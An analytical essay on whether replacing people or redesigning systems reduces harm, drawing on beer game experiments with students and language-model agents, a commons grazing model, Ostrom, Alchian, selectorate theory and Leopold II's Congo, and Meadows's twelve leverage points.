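Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told 44 business students that customer demand each week would be a random number from 0 to 8, with every number equally likely, and left this on the board throughout the game. Orders still varied more at the next stage up the chain in 82 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the swings did not grow along the chain. All 44 students gave the supply line less weight than the stock on hand when placing orders.

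In a further study, Croson and Donohue showed another 44 students a live chart of everyone's stock. The chart helped somewhat, mainly at the factory end, and the 82 percent fell to 69 percent. But 42 of the 44 still gave the supply line too little weight. Twenty logistics professionals made the same mistake in an informal version without the chart, though many already knew the game.

Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, made the task easier still. Customers bought exactly four cases every week, and every player saw this on the screen and passed a quiz on it. The chain started in balance with no stock and no backlog, so the players only had to order four cases a week for 48 weeks.

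None of the ten teams stayed close to four. The median value of b was 0.08. Nearly three-quarters of the players departed from four before anything had gone wrong for them, most often by ordering a few extra cases. Several said afterwards that they had understood the best policy but did not trust their teammates to follow it. When a player ordered a little extra for safety, the supplier ran short and the swings began.

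Croson and colleagues then tried three changes, each with new players from the same student pool:

- They announced the best ordering rule to everyone. The median standard deviation of orders, a measure of how widely they vary, fell from 15.7 cases to 5.4.
- They also announced the rule to players whose three teammates were computers that followed it. The human players' orders had a median standard deviation of 1.7, against 3.9 for retailers in the original version, who also faced constant demand.
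- They left the rule unannounced but gave every player 12 cases of stock at the start. The median standard deviation fell to 3.8, and the median team cost fell from $9,151 to $1,890.

The typical player still ignored most of the supply line in all three versions. The median b ranged from 0.10 to 0.24, and none of the values differed reliably from the original 0.08. Spare stock cut the typical team's costs by 79 percent even though players ordered no better, because it reduced the damage their bad habit did. This is the best evidence for Meadows in the series of beer game experiments, although the 79 percent figure leaves out a few extreme teams, and the difference is less certain with them included.

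Better information did not correct the underlying error, though. People who made it in one version of the game made it again in another, which suggests that it comes mostly from how people think about delays and only partly from their position in the supply chain.

### Practice

Experience might remove the error if it comes from the player. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the distributor for 20 games of 52 weeks each, while a computer played the other three positions. They varied when demand changed from game to game so that players couldn't memorise the timing. The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the last. Half the players thought aloud as they decided, and by the end they mentioned goods on order about three times as often as at the start.

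In a second experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed information that players did not need, such as the other companies' stock. New players' costs started at $218 instead of $372, so the simpler screen helped beginners a lot. By the twentieth game their costs had fallen to $86, barely below the $91 of players who had learned with the cluttered screen.

The same person in the same post can evidently learn a much better decision rule, so a firm that replaces its managers every year may lose that learning. But these distributors had calm, predictable neighbours. Practice may help less when three other beginners are placing erratic orders along the chain.

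### AI agents in the four posts

Human players differ in ways that are hard to control, and few will play the same game 30 times. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in all four roles. This allows a cleaner test of replacement because an experimenter can swap the player and keep everything else the same.

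When Long and colleagues replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini, the chain's costs fell by 70 percent. Replacing Meta's Llama 3.3 with the newer Llama 4 Maverick cut costs by 82 percent. They also compared the agents with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. GPT-5 mini, with no other help, had costs 33 percent below those of the student teams. Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had costs 77 percent below the students'.

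Their best result, again with Qwen-3 4B, was 80 percent below the students. In that setup the agents also had reworded instructions, information about customers' current orders and a budget they could not exceed. Qwen-3 4B had already reached 77 percent without those changes, so nearly all of the gain came from replacing the humans.

Redesign helped the older GPT-4o mini far more. Without any changes, its costs were about twice the students'. With shared information, spending limits and reworded instructions, its costs were 32 percent below the students'. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 percent below the students' with none of these changes, so replacing the player brought the chain to almost the same cost as redesigning the work.

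Each change made on its own followed a similar pattern. A spending limit cut costs by 39 percent for GPT-4o mini, 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 3 percent for Qwen-3 4B. Showing every agent current customer orders cut them by 38, 18 and 7 percent, respectively. So how much a redesign achieves depends heavily on how badly the current players are doing.

The results also varied widely when Long and colleagues ran each of these games 30 times with identical demand. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst run, and Qwen-3 4B's averaged 1,585 but reached 2,847. Asking Qwen-3 4B for each order 10 or even 100 times and taking the most common answer did not stabilise the supply chain.

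Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found even larger differences with three small models in a similar chain. In two runs of the same game, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in the first and 134 times in the second. A fire at the supplier's plant seemed to make one model's swings far worse in one set of games but hardly mattered in another. Delays and backlogs magnify small early differences, so a single run is weak evidence of how good the player is. Similarly, one better year after a company replaces a manager is weak evidence that the new manager is better.

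Long and colleagues also changed the player by training Qwen-3 4B on practice games. When they pooled the experience of all four posts into one model and put a copy in each post, average costs fell from 1,585 to 952 and the results became much steadier. When they trained four separate models, each on the costs of its own post, the chain did worse than with no training. This fits Meadows's view that people who each look after their own part can damage the whole.

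### The same agents under different arrangements

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that lets us compare redesign with replacement directly. It used an older and a stronger model from each of two families, DeepSeek and GPT. Each model played 32 games in which the agents saw only their own stock and 32 in which they saw everyone's. The table gives the median variance of orders, so lower numbers mean smaller swings.

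| Model in all four posts | Own stock only | Everyone's stock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (stronger) | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 (stronger) | 13.9 | 11.9 |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the baseline, sharing the information reduced the variance by 41 percent, and using the stronger model reduced it by 34 percent. With GPT-4.1 as the baseline, sharing the information reduced it by 10 percent, and using the stronger model reduced it by 40 percent. Making both changes cut the variance roughly in half in each model family.

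On this evidence, redesign does not reliably beat replacement. The comparison is narrow, because showing people each other's stock is a fairly mild redesign, and the agents had instructions to minimise their own costs rather than the team's. Meadows would probably have wanted to change that goal first.

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested four recent models in a beer game chain that imports its goods through a port. In normal weather, with the same positions and the same information, the chain's total cost was 618 with GPT-6.1 Terra and 1,051 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a fixed formula that counted the whole supply line, the cost was 593, lower than with any of the four models. With a formula based on the average habits of Sterman's human players, it was 1,284.

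Joo and colleagues then simulated an approaching typhoon, with an even chance that the port would close for three days. In some runs the agents got a warning several days ahead, and in others they learned of the closure only when the authorities announced it. The warning raised the average cost of all four AI chains. For GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol the increase could easily be due to chance, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse with the warning under all ten patterns of demand. In three of the four chains, even the retailer and the wholesaler stocked up noticeably, although the port did not supply them directly. The fixed formula, with a small extra buffer at the importer alone, did slightly better with the same warning.

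Sonnet 5.5 lost the most and counted the smallest share of its supply line, at most 27 percent, compared with 47 to 90 percent for the other three models. Four models are too few to prove a connection, but the ordering rule gives a reason to expect one, because an agent that forgets what it has already ordered will keep responding to the same warning day after day.

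## How rivals and selection cancel one person's restraint

The four players in the beer game are on the same team, so a player who orders more carefully makes things easier for the others. In many systems, though, people are rivals, and when a newcomer takes less, the others can take more. If restraint loses the newcomer money or support, someone less restrained may soon replace them. Either mechanism can leave a harm in place even if the newcomer makes much better decisions than their predecessor.

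### Policy resistance

Policy resistance is Meadows's name for the trap in which several actors pull one stock towards different goals. Her example is the supply of drugs on a city's streets. Addicts want plenty, the police want very little, and dealers want an amount that keeps prices steady. If the police intercept more shipments at the border, the supply falls and the street price rises. Addicts then commit more crimes to pay for their drugs, and suppliers use their higher profits to buy planes and boats to get around the patrols. The supply ends up near where it started, although everyone is working harder.

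Each actor runs a balancing loop that pulls the supply toward a different goal. A more determined police chief strengthens one loop, but this widens the gap between the supply and what the other actors want, so they push back harder. If the chief eases off, the others pull the supply closer to where they want it. Even jailing a crime leader may only leave a vacancy for a rival.

Her other example is Romania, where the government banned abortion for most women under 45 in the mid-1960s to increase the population. Meadows says the birth rate tripled, but annual figures show it nearly doubling, from about 14 births per thousand people in 1966 to 27 in 1967. It then fell most of the way back, mainly because women had dangerous illegal abortions. She says that the maternal death rate tripled and that poor families left many unwanted children in orphanages.

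Romania's abortion ban complicates the view that redesign works better than replacement. The ban was a new rule backed by a dictatorship, yet ordinary families defeated its purpose. Policy resistance can defeat new rules as well as new people if the other actors keep their old goals. After the overthrow of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had imposed the ban, the new government repealed it at once. The new rulers could make a difference because they had the power to change the rule, which is the exception Meadows allowed for.

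Meadows advises actors to stop pushing against one another and look for a goal they share. She praises Sweden, which worried about its birth rate in the 1930s. The government decided that it and the public shared the goal of every child being wanted and well cared for, so it paid for contraception, obstetric care and schooling. The birth rate has since gone up and down without causing panic. Finding a shared goal is a reasonable way to end a pointless struggle, but the Swedish example doesn't show that doing so would have raised the birth rate.

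### Ten herders and a pasture

In the tragedy of the commons, the actors all want the same scarce resource, unlike those in a policy-resistant system, who want different things. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Meadows traced the problem to a missing feedback loop, because the state of the grass has too little influence on how many animals the herdsmen keep.

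A small model shows what happens when one restrained person joins such a group. Ten herders share a pasture, and each animal is worth 110 minus the total herd, because more animals mean thinner animals. A herder with x animals in a total herd of H therefore earns

x × (110 − H)

If each herder looks after their own earnings, each keeps 10 animals. The herd is then 100, each animal is worth 10, and each herder earns 100. Nobody can do better alone, since a herder who went up to 11 animals or down to 9 would earn 99. But the herders would do best as a group with 55 animals in total. Each animal would be worth 55, and each herder would earn 302.5 from 5.5 animals. (The fractions are easiest to read as averages over several years.)

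The herders don't stay at 55 animals, because adding one more gains its owner 48.5, while the other nine herders together lose 49.5. The owner therefore has a reason to add it, even though the group loses 1 overall.

Suppose someone who keeps only 5.5 animals, for the good of the pasture, replaces one of the self-interested herders. Each remaining animal is then worth more, so the other nine herders have a reason to expand, and each goes from 10 animals to 10.45. Together they add 4.05 animals, offsetting most of the newcomer's reduction of 4.5, and the herd falls only from 100 to 99.55. The newcomer earns about 57, and each of the others earns about 109.

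Further replacements help surprisingly little until nearly everyone is restrained:

| Restrained herders | Total herd | Earnings of each restrained herder | Earnings of each other herder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 99.55 | 57 | 109 |
| 5 | 96.25 | 76 | 189 |
| 9 | 79.75 | 166 | 915 |
| 10 | 55 | 302.5 | – |

Replacing half the herders with restrained ones cuts the total herd by less than 4 percent. Until there are eight restrained herders, each of them earns less than the 100 they would have made in the free-for-all. Combined earnings are highest when all ten are restrained, but any one of them could then increase their herd to 30.25 animals and earn about 915.

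A levy of 49.5 per animal also brings the herd to 55, with the same ten self-interested herders. The levy equals the cost that one more animal would impose on the other nine herders when the herd is at its best total. After paying it, each herder keeps only 30.25 of their earnings, compared with the 100 they made by overgrazing, so they would have good reason to resist it unless the money came back to them. If each receives a tenth of the proceeds, whatever the size of their own herd, they end up with 302.5.

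Under the levy, the other herders' responses protect the pasture. Suppose one newcomer insists on keeping 10 animals whatever they cost. The others each cut back from 5.5 to 5.05 and the herd rises only to 55.45, so one person's greed now makes about as little difference as one person's restraint did before the levy.

In this model, redesign is far more effective than replacing one person, as Meadows would expect. But much of this result comes from several assumptions built into the model.

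The other herders can cancel one person's restraint only if they can get more animals. Otherwise, the herd would fall by the full 4.5. With n herders, the others cancel (n − 1)/n of that restraint, which is nine-tenths here but only half when two people share the pasture. A restrained newcomer can therefore have much more effect in a small group.

The model also treats damage as gradual and leaves out lasting harm to the grass, although Meadows's version of the trap requires a resource that recovers less well once overused. If the pasture collapsed at 99.8 animals, removing 0.45 of an animal would save it. The newcomer in the model controls only their own herd, but one who could impose the levy would make a large difference.

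The most disputable assumption is that the herders never talk, make agreements or punish anyone.

### Ostrom's reply

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, thought people were too quick to assume that every commons works like Hardin's pasture. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases of users who had looked after a shared resource under rules they made themselves, in some places for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more, and kept half the fine.

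In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers spent about ten years developing a rota for fishing spots. They drew lots each September and then moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The rota took little effort to enforce, because fishers had a strong reason to object if they found someone else in their good spot for the day.

These communities relied on limits, ways of noticing when people broke them, and penalties, all of which are part of a system's structure, rather than on good character. Hardin had proposed private property or legal coercion, and Meadows largely followed him. Ostrom's cases show that the people caught in the trap can sometimes build the missing feedback loop themselves. Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have specified an "unmanaged" commons.

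Ostrom gave trust a larger role than Hardin did. Suppose all ten herders have agreed to keep 5.5 animals each, and one cheats by keeping 30.25. The cheat gains about 612 that year. If the others notice and go back to looking after themselves, the cheat then earns 100 a year instead of 302.5, and by the fourth year has lost more than the cheating brought in. The agreement can hold among self-interested people if they expect to share the pasture for a long time and trust one another to keep watch. Herders who doubt that the others will keep to the agreement have little reason to keep to it themselves.

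Replacing one person can therefore badly damage a commons that depends on trust. If a cheat replaces one of ten restrained herders, the total herd grows by 45 percent, even before anyone retaliates. When all the herders are already grazing without restraint, replacing one with a restrained newcomer shrinks the herd by less than half a percent.

Ostrom also worked with James Walker and Roy Gardner on a laboratory test of talking and punishment, published in 1992. Students who could fine one another but not talk gained little, because the cost of the fines offset the benefits. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned close to the maximum possible.

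It is hard to say how often communities manage this outside a laboratory. Ostrom also described failures, including Turkish fishing grounds where rival groups of boats never agreed on limits. Surviving records may also overstate success, since a commons that has lasted five centuries is more likely to have left them than one that collapsed after ten years.

### How survival removes the restrained

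Hardin also thought that relying on conscience would gradually reduce the number of people who have one. He argued that only people with a conscience respond to an appeal to have fewer children, so if parents pass on their attitudes, each generation will contain fewer people who respond. This has been a poor forecast about population, since birth rates have fallen across most of the world, usually without the coercion he called for. But the same logic can apply wherever people lose their place because they show restraint.

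Selection applies to the herders if each household needs, say, 60 a year to get by. The restrained newcomer earns 57, gives up and sells. An ordinary herder takes over, and the herd goes back to 100. A later visitor would find ten self-interested herders and might conclude that herding makes people selfish.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian pointed out that economists needn't assume, as they usually did, that firms know how to maximise profit, because firms that make losses disappear whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the gasoline moves to another road, different travellers get through, although nobody has changed course.

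Selection differs from bounded rationality, where a post leads different people to make similar decisions. Alchian's travellers go on behaving differently from one another, but only some of them remain in the system. We can't tell which mechanism is at work from a long record of harm or from interviews with the people who remain. In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every employer says they have not adjusted their workforce. The average firm still ends up with fewer workers per unit of capital, because firms that depend heavily on labour are more likely to fail.

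Alchian's test for survival is fairly lenient, though. A firm has to make some profit, but not as much as possible. If the herders' households needed only 50 a year, the restrained herder could stay indefinitely on 57. Likewise, a profitable paper mill can afford a filter that the law doesn't require, but a mill that barely breaks even can't. Selection removes restraint only when it costs more than a person or firm can spare, so selection should be strongest where competition is fierce and margins are thin.

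Luck weakens selection further. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back level with the other player. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a ruthless firm that has lasted a century may have survived because it was ruthless, or it may have been lucky. Alchian expected firms to imitate whatever successful ones seem to have in common, so other firms will probably copy it either way. A harmful practice can therefore spread even when no owner is replaced.

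Votes and promotions can select against restraint, just as profits can. A mayor who closes the polluting plant that employs half the town may lose the next election. A company that promotes the managers with the best quarterly figures will gradually fill its upper ranks with people who put those figures first. Selection can begin even earlier, when people decide whether to apply for public posts.

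### Leaders who must pay their supporters

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, with two colleagues, developed a theory of how this works for heads of government. Its two main terms are the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, and the selectorate, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) define as the citizens who have a chance of joining that coalition. Both groups are large in a democracy with universal suffrage, while a dictator who holds rigged elections has a large selectorate but a very small coalition.

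The size of the coalition affects how a ruler can best keep its support. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. A coalition of 1,000 could get $100,000 each, more than almost any road or clinic is worth to them. Five million voters would get only $20 each, and most of them would rather have the roads and clinics. Supporters in a small coalition also have more to lose by deserting. If a million people could take their places, they are unlikely to be in the next ruler's coalition.

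A dictator who spent the supporters' money on village schools would therefore risk losing power to a rival who promised to return the money to them. But supporters who fear losing their places are also cheap to satisfy, so the dictator usually has money left over. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, accepts that a public-spirited autocrat can spend this surplus on good works, and gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as examples. Democratic leaders have little left over and must act as if they were public-spirited, whether they are or not. Although the theory explains harm by institutions, it implies that a ruler's character has more influence in a dictatorship than in a democracy.

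### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Bueno de Mesquita's main example is Leopold II, king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personal owner of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he had to work with ministers and an elected parliament. He supported a large programme of public works in 1886 and a law banning the employment of children under twelve in 1889.

In the Congo, which he never visited, Leopold depended only on the men he hired. His government forced villagers to collect rubber and paid its armed force, the Force Publique, low wages plus commissions. Its soldiers tortured and killed people who fell short of their quotas, and cut off hands as proof of the killings. One soldier told a Danish missionary that their commissioner had promised them shorter service if they brought in plenty of hands.

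The same man promoted reform in one country while plundering another, which is strong evidence that character alone doesn't explain his conduct. But this case, like Meadows's example of the critic who joins a big business, compares one person in two positions, so it can't show what a different owner would have done in the Congo.

To answer that, Bueno de Mesquita turns to Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in the Congo in 1965 and ruled for 32 years. Mobutu also depended on a small coalition and grew rich while the Congolese stayed poor, even by African standards. The resemblance supports the theory. But by Bueno de Mesquita's account, Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands. That difference is too large to treat the outcomes as the same, though it may have little to do with the men themselves, since their regimes were more than half a century apart.

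Another difficulty is that Leopold inherited Belgium's constitution but designed the Congo's government himself. Bueno de Mesquita argues that any leader free to choose would depend on as few people as possible. If that is wrong, and a kinder owner would have set up a different kind of government, then Leopold's character partly shaped the structure in the Congo.

Belgium also fits the theory imperfectly. Early in Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote. Canon van Vlaanderen's *Bloodbath in Leuven* puts the share at barely 2 percent as late as 1892, and says that parliament extended the vote to all men in 1893 under pressure from protests and strikes. Bueno de Mesquita credits Leopold with helping to promote universal male suffrage, but workers outside the winning coalition seem to have forced the change. His graphs also use a standard index of democracy as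 a proxy for coalition size, so they can't separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of other features of democracy.

Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, argues that the usual accounts pay too much attention to Leopold's character and motives. Roes describes a state with too little money and too few staff to control its agents. These agents earned bonuses for output, copied the terror tactics of slave traders in the east, and worked through local chiefs and armed guards who had their own aims. When villagers resisted, officials often responded with more violence. The extent of the violence varied greatly by region, and Roes considers a firm estimate of the deaths impossible.

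This account is in some ways closer to Meadows than the coalition theory is, because it explains the violence by how the actions of many people combined. Leopold still matters in it, since Roes also says that he personally and relentlessly pressed his subordinates to produce more, and that he kept the administration very short of money even after rubber had made it profitable.

*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, by Lowes and Montero, offers a cleaner test of structure. Leopold's state granted parts of the northern Congo, within arbitrary borders, to private rubber companies. Lowes and Montero compared places on either side of these borders and found that people inside the former concessions still have significantly worse education, wealth and health. Leopold ruled both sides, so he can't explain the difference. The companies' agents might explain some of it, since they also differed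 from the officials outside the concessions.

Belgium took the Congo from Leopold in 1908, and a new colonial charter banned private companies from using forced labour. *After Red Rubber*, by Van Oost and Henriet, examines what followed in Aruwimi, a rubber district in the north. Many public servants kept their jobs, and the Lomami company kept its concession. In 1908 the company had 43 commercial agents there, more than there were state officials in the whole district. Its agents were still using weapons against villagers in 1911.

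In April 1910 the district commissioner led an operation that killed a reported 167 men, women and children. Three days after it ended, Leopold's successor, Albert I, told an audience in Belgium that the country no longer colonised as it had in the past. Parts of the district kept paying tax in rubber until 1912, when hardly any wild rubber was left.

A new king and rules that nobody enforced evidently did little for Aruwimi in those years. Meadows would attribute this to the structure that remained. But many of the people remained too, and they had learned their methods under Leopold, so the case doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

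The new government did investigate abuses more than the old one had. In 1914 it removed an official named Dandoy, who was accused of abducting a girl and abusing soldiers' wives, although a court had acquitted him of the abduction. To protect his career in the Belgian army, the government recorded that he had left because of illness. The next man in his post would not have learned from that record what the government would punish.

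## The twelve leverage points and the low rank of replacing people

Meadows ranked twelve leverage points, places in a system where a small change can produce a large change in behaviour. She put hiring and firing in the weakest of the twelve, along with tax rates and subsidies. The Belgian government used this kind of intervention when it removed Dandoy from his post.

### From nine items to twelve

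Meadows first wrote the list at a meeting about new rules for world trade, including the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization. She grew angry as she listened, because she thought the participants were inventing a huge new system without knowing how it would behave, and that the controls they proposed were far too weak. She went to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene in a system. One person called the list brilliant, and another was puzzled by it.

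Meadows explained the nine items in a 1997 article for Whole Earth magazine, and Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted it. Her longer 1999 essay, which most people now cite, lists twelve items, and a lower number means more leverage. Two of the three additions, buffers and delays, came out of older items, and the third had been an afterthought numbered zero.

| Rank in 1999 | Place to intervene | Position in 1997 |
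|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | 9 |
| 11 | Sizes of buffers | part of 8 |
| 10 | Physical layout of stocks and flows | 8 |
| 9 | Lengths of delays | part of 9 |
| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | 7 |
| 7 | Strength of reinforcing loops | 6 |
| 6 | Information flows | 5 |
| 5 | Rules | 4 |
| 4 | Self-organisation | 3 |
| 3 | Goals | 2 |
| 2 | Paradigms, or shared beliefs | 1 |
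| 1 | Freedom from any one paradigm | added as 0 |

Meadows's two accounts of what she wrote on the flip chart differ slightly, so she was evidently still revising the order. In the 1999 version, material flows come above both kinds of feedback loop, and power over the rules replaces self-organisation.

The list also doesn't specify which direction to push each leverage point. Forrester liked to say that people in a company usually know where the leverage point is but are pushing it in the wrong direction. His example was economic growth. World leaders treat it as the cure for poverty and environmental damage, but in his world model it was a cause of both.

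### Numbers and physical layout

Item 12 covers parameters, the numbers that set the size of each flow in a system. In Meadows's view, for example, limits on campaign contributions never clean up politics, whatever amount legislators choose. She says parameters "rarely change behavior", where behaviour means a pattern over time, such as growth, stagnation or wild swings.

That claim is narrower than it sounds. Suppose that each year a lake receives 100 tonnes of a pollutant and flushes out a tenth of what it holds. The pollutant levels off at 1,000 tonnes. If a stricter standard cuts the inflow to 70 tonnes, it levels off at 700. The pattern is the same, but the water holds 30 percent less of the pollutant, which matters to people who drink it. Meadows accepts that numbers can matter in the short term and to anyone "standing directly in the flow".

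Item 11 is the size of buffers, which are stocks large enough relative to their flows to absorb shocks. Soils in the eastern United States suffer more from acid rain than western soils because they hold less calcium to neutralise the acid. A bigger buffer steadies a system, but one that is too big makes the system slow to respond.

Item 10 is a system's physical layout, which has enormous effects. Hungary's road builders routed all traffic from one side of the country to the other through central Budapest, causing pollution and delays that speed limits and traffic lights could not easily fix. Rebuilding is slow and expensive, so Meadows thought the leverage was mostly in getting the design right at the start.

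### Feedback

Item 9 is the length of delays compared with how fast the system changes. A power plant takes several years to build and then runs for about thirty. If demand shifts quickly, utilities inevitably build too many plants and then too few.

Item 8 is the strength of balancing loops relative to the impacts they have to correct. Traditional controls on fishing worked well enough until fishing boats began using radar and drift nets. The controls were as strong as before, but they could not limit the much larger catches that the new equipment made possible.

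Item 7 is the gain of reinforcing loops, or how much each turn of the loop adds. Suppose 100 people have an infection and each passes it to 1.1 others on average. The tenth round of transmission then produces about 259 new cases. If each passes it to 0.9 others instead, the tenth round produces about 35. Meadows thought that slowing a reinforcing loop usually achieves more than strengthening the loops that restrain it, just as a driver going too fast does better to slow down than to ask for better brakes.

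The infection rate is also a parameter, so this example is an exception to item 12. Meadows says numbers become leverage points when they move into a range that sets off something higher on the list, as happens here between 1.1 and 0.9.

### Information and rules

Item 6 is the flow of information. Sending information to someone who lacked it can create a new feedback loop, as in her story of households that used less electricity when they could see the meter. But the information has to come in a form that gives people a reason to act well. If every user of an aquifer learns that the water level is falling, they may race to pump out what is left. Meadows prefers a water price that rises steeply once people pump faster than rain refills the aquifer.

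Item 5 is the rules, including incentives, punishments and constraints. Meadows asked her students to imagine a college that gave each class a single shared grade. The same students would then have a reason to help one another. Power over the rules matters even more, which is why lobbyists gather when Congress writes laws. At the trade meeting, she was alarmed that corporations were designing rules for their own benefit, mostly in private.

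Item 4 is self-organisation, a system's ability to change its own structure. The immune system, for example, can develop responses to some threats it has never encountered. Self-organisation needs varied raw material and a way to test it, so Meadows regarded the loss of species and human cultures as a loss of future options. The fishers of Alanya similarly developed their own rules, spending a decade working out a rota.

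### Goals and beliefs

Item 3 is the goal of the whole system, which makes everything lower on the list conform to it. Meadows thought the real goal of most corporations was to grow and bring customers, suppliers and regulators under their control. They would name profit as their goal, but she considered it only a condition for staying in business. She thought the pursuit of growth and control was harmful only when no higher-level feedback loop, such as a government determined to keep markets competitive, restrained it.

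Item 2 is the paradigm, the shared and mostly unspoken beliefs from which goals and rules arise. Forrester argued that it hardly matters how a country writes its tax law, because people share an idea of a fair distribution of taxes and push the actual distribution towards it through exemptions, cheating and complaints.

Item 1 is the ability to hold any paradigm loosely, knowing that none is the whole truth, and to choose one that suits the purpose. Meadows suggests that a reader who has no purpose can listen to the universe. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, says Meadows's account of the top items tends towards the spiritual or metaphysical, and complains that it gives designers no clear way to reach the places that are supposed to matter most.

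### New hands on the same faucets

Meadows discusses hiring and firing briefly, under the leverage point she calls numbers. She writes that putting different hands on the faucets may change how fast they turn, but if the faucets, plumbing, information, rules and goals stay the same, "the system isn't going to change much". In the 1997 article, her example is that Bill Clinton was different from George Bush, but not all that different. In the 1999 essay, she compares Clinton with Bob Dole, the Republican he beat in 1996.

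Both comparisons are weak tests. Bush and Clinton both served as president, but in different years and with different Congresses. Dole never became president, so we can only guess what he would have done. Meadows doesn't say how large a difference would count as "all that different".

Meadows (1996) illustrates her point better in *The System is Rotten, but Vote Anyway*, a column she wrote three weeks before that year's presidential election. She examined the candidates' dispute over Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Total spending would rise under either Clinton's or Dole's budget, yet retirees would pay more for less coverage, and they would lose more under Dole. Nobody in the debates asked why health care costs were rising so fast. The candidates disagreed about how much to spend but left the structure of the system alone. Still, a retiree with a small pension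 could reasonably think the difference was worth a vote, and the headline suggests that Meadows agreed.

If replacing someone is a change of parameter, it should have the same exceptions as other parameter changes. A new health minister who brings the infection rate down from 1.1 to 0.9 has changed only a parameter, but the epidemic ends. In the beer game, raising one number in Sterman's ordering rule, the share of beer on order that a player counts, removes most of the swings. Meadows doesn't apply her exception to people, but her reasoning allows it.

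### The exception for people at the top

Meadows returns to this subject in her discussion of system goals, where she calls changing the players a weak intervention "as long as the players fit into the same old system". The exception is a person at the top who can change the system's goal. She had watched new leaders do this "only very occasionally", in places as different as Dartmouth College and Nazi Germany.

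Meadows's main example is Ronald Reagan. Earlier presidents had asked citizens to serve the government or offered them its help. Reagan said the goal was to get government off people's backs, and she thought this had thoroughly changed behaviour in the United States and even abroad.

Meadows concedes that larger changes in the system let Reagan get away with changing the government's goal. Some of those changes came before he took office. Congress ended most economic regulation of airlines in 1978 and loosened regulation of trucking in 1980, both under Jimmy Carter. Voters also chose Reagan knowing what he stood for, so his election may have been partly a result of the new goal. Meadows advises inferring a system's purpose from what it does, and by that test the record is mixed. The top rate of income tax fell from 70 percent to 28, while federal spending fell only from about 22 percent of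 the economy to about 21.

Meadows discusses Mikhail Gorbachev under rules. He opened up information with glasnost and changed economic rules with perestroika, she writes, "and look what happened". The Soviet Union, which he had tried to hold together, collapsed. A newcomer can clearly have an enormous effect without getting the result they wanted. Gorbachev's case also makes the exception wider than Meadows states it, because he changed information and rules, items 6 and 5 on her list, and many people who will never set a nation's goals have some control over information and rules.

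The scope of the exception depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Murphy argues that leverage is "fractal", since any system contains smaller systems with their own leverage points, and relative, since a policymaker can change a rule far more easily than a student activist can. A head teacher cannot rewrite the national curriculum but can change the timetable, the discipline policy and what the staff are trying to achieve. The head is therefore at the top of the relevant system if the harm is bullying in that school, but if the harm is a national shortage of teachers, the head can make only small adjustments, as could any replacement.

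Meadows's advice about paradigms raises a harder problem. Drawing on Thomas Kuhn, who wrote about revolutions in science, she recommends repeatedly pointing out the failures of the old paradigm, speaking with assurance from the new one, and working with open-minded people. She also says to "insert people with the new paradigm in places of public visibility and power". Here she recommends a change of personnel as a way to change paradigms, which rank second on her list of leverage points.

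The two passages are consistent if the list ranks what changes, not how it is changed. Legislators can pass a law that alters a tax rate (item 12), builds a road (10), opens government files (6) or rewrites the constitution (5), so passing a law has no single rank. Likewise, an appointment may alter only how quickly an office handles its cases, or it may bring in someone who changes the office's rules or its understanding of its purpose. On this reading, Meadows should not have given hiring and firing a fixed place at item 12.

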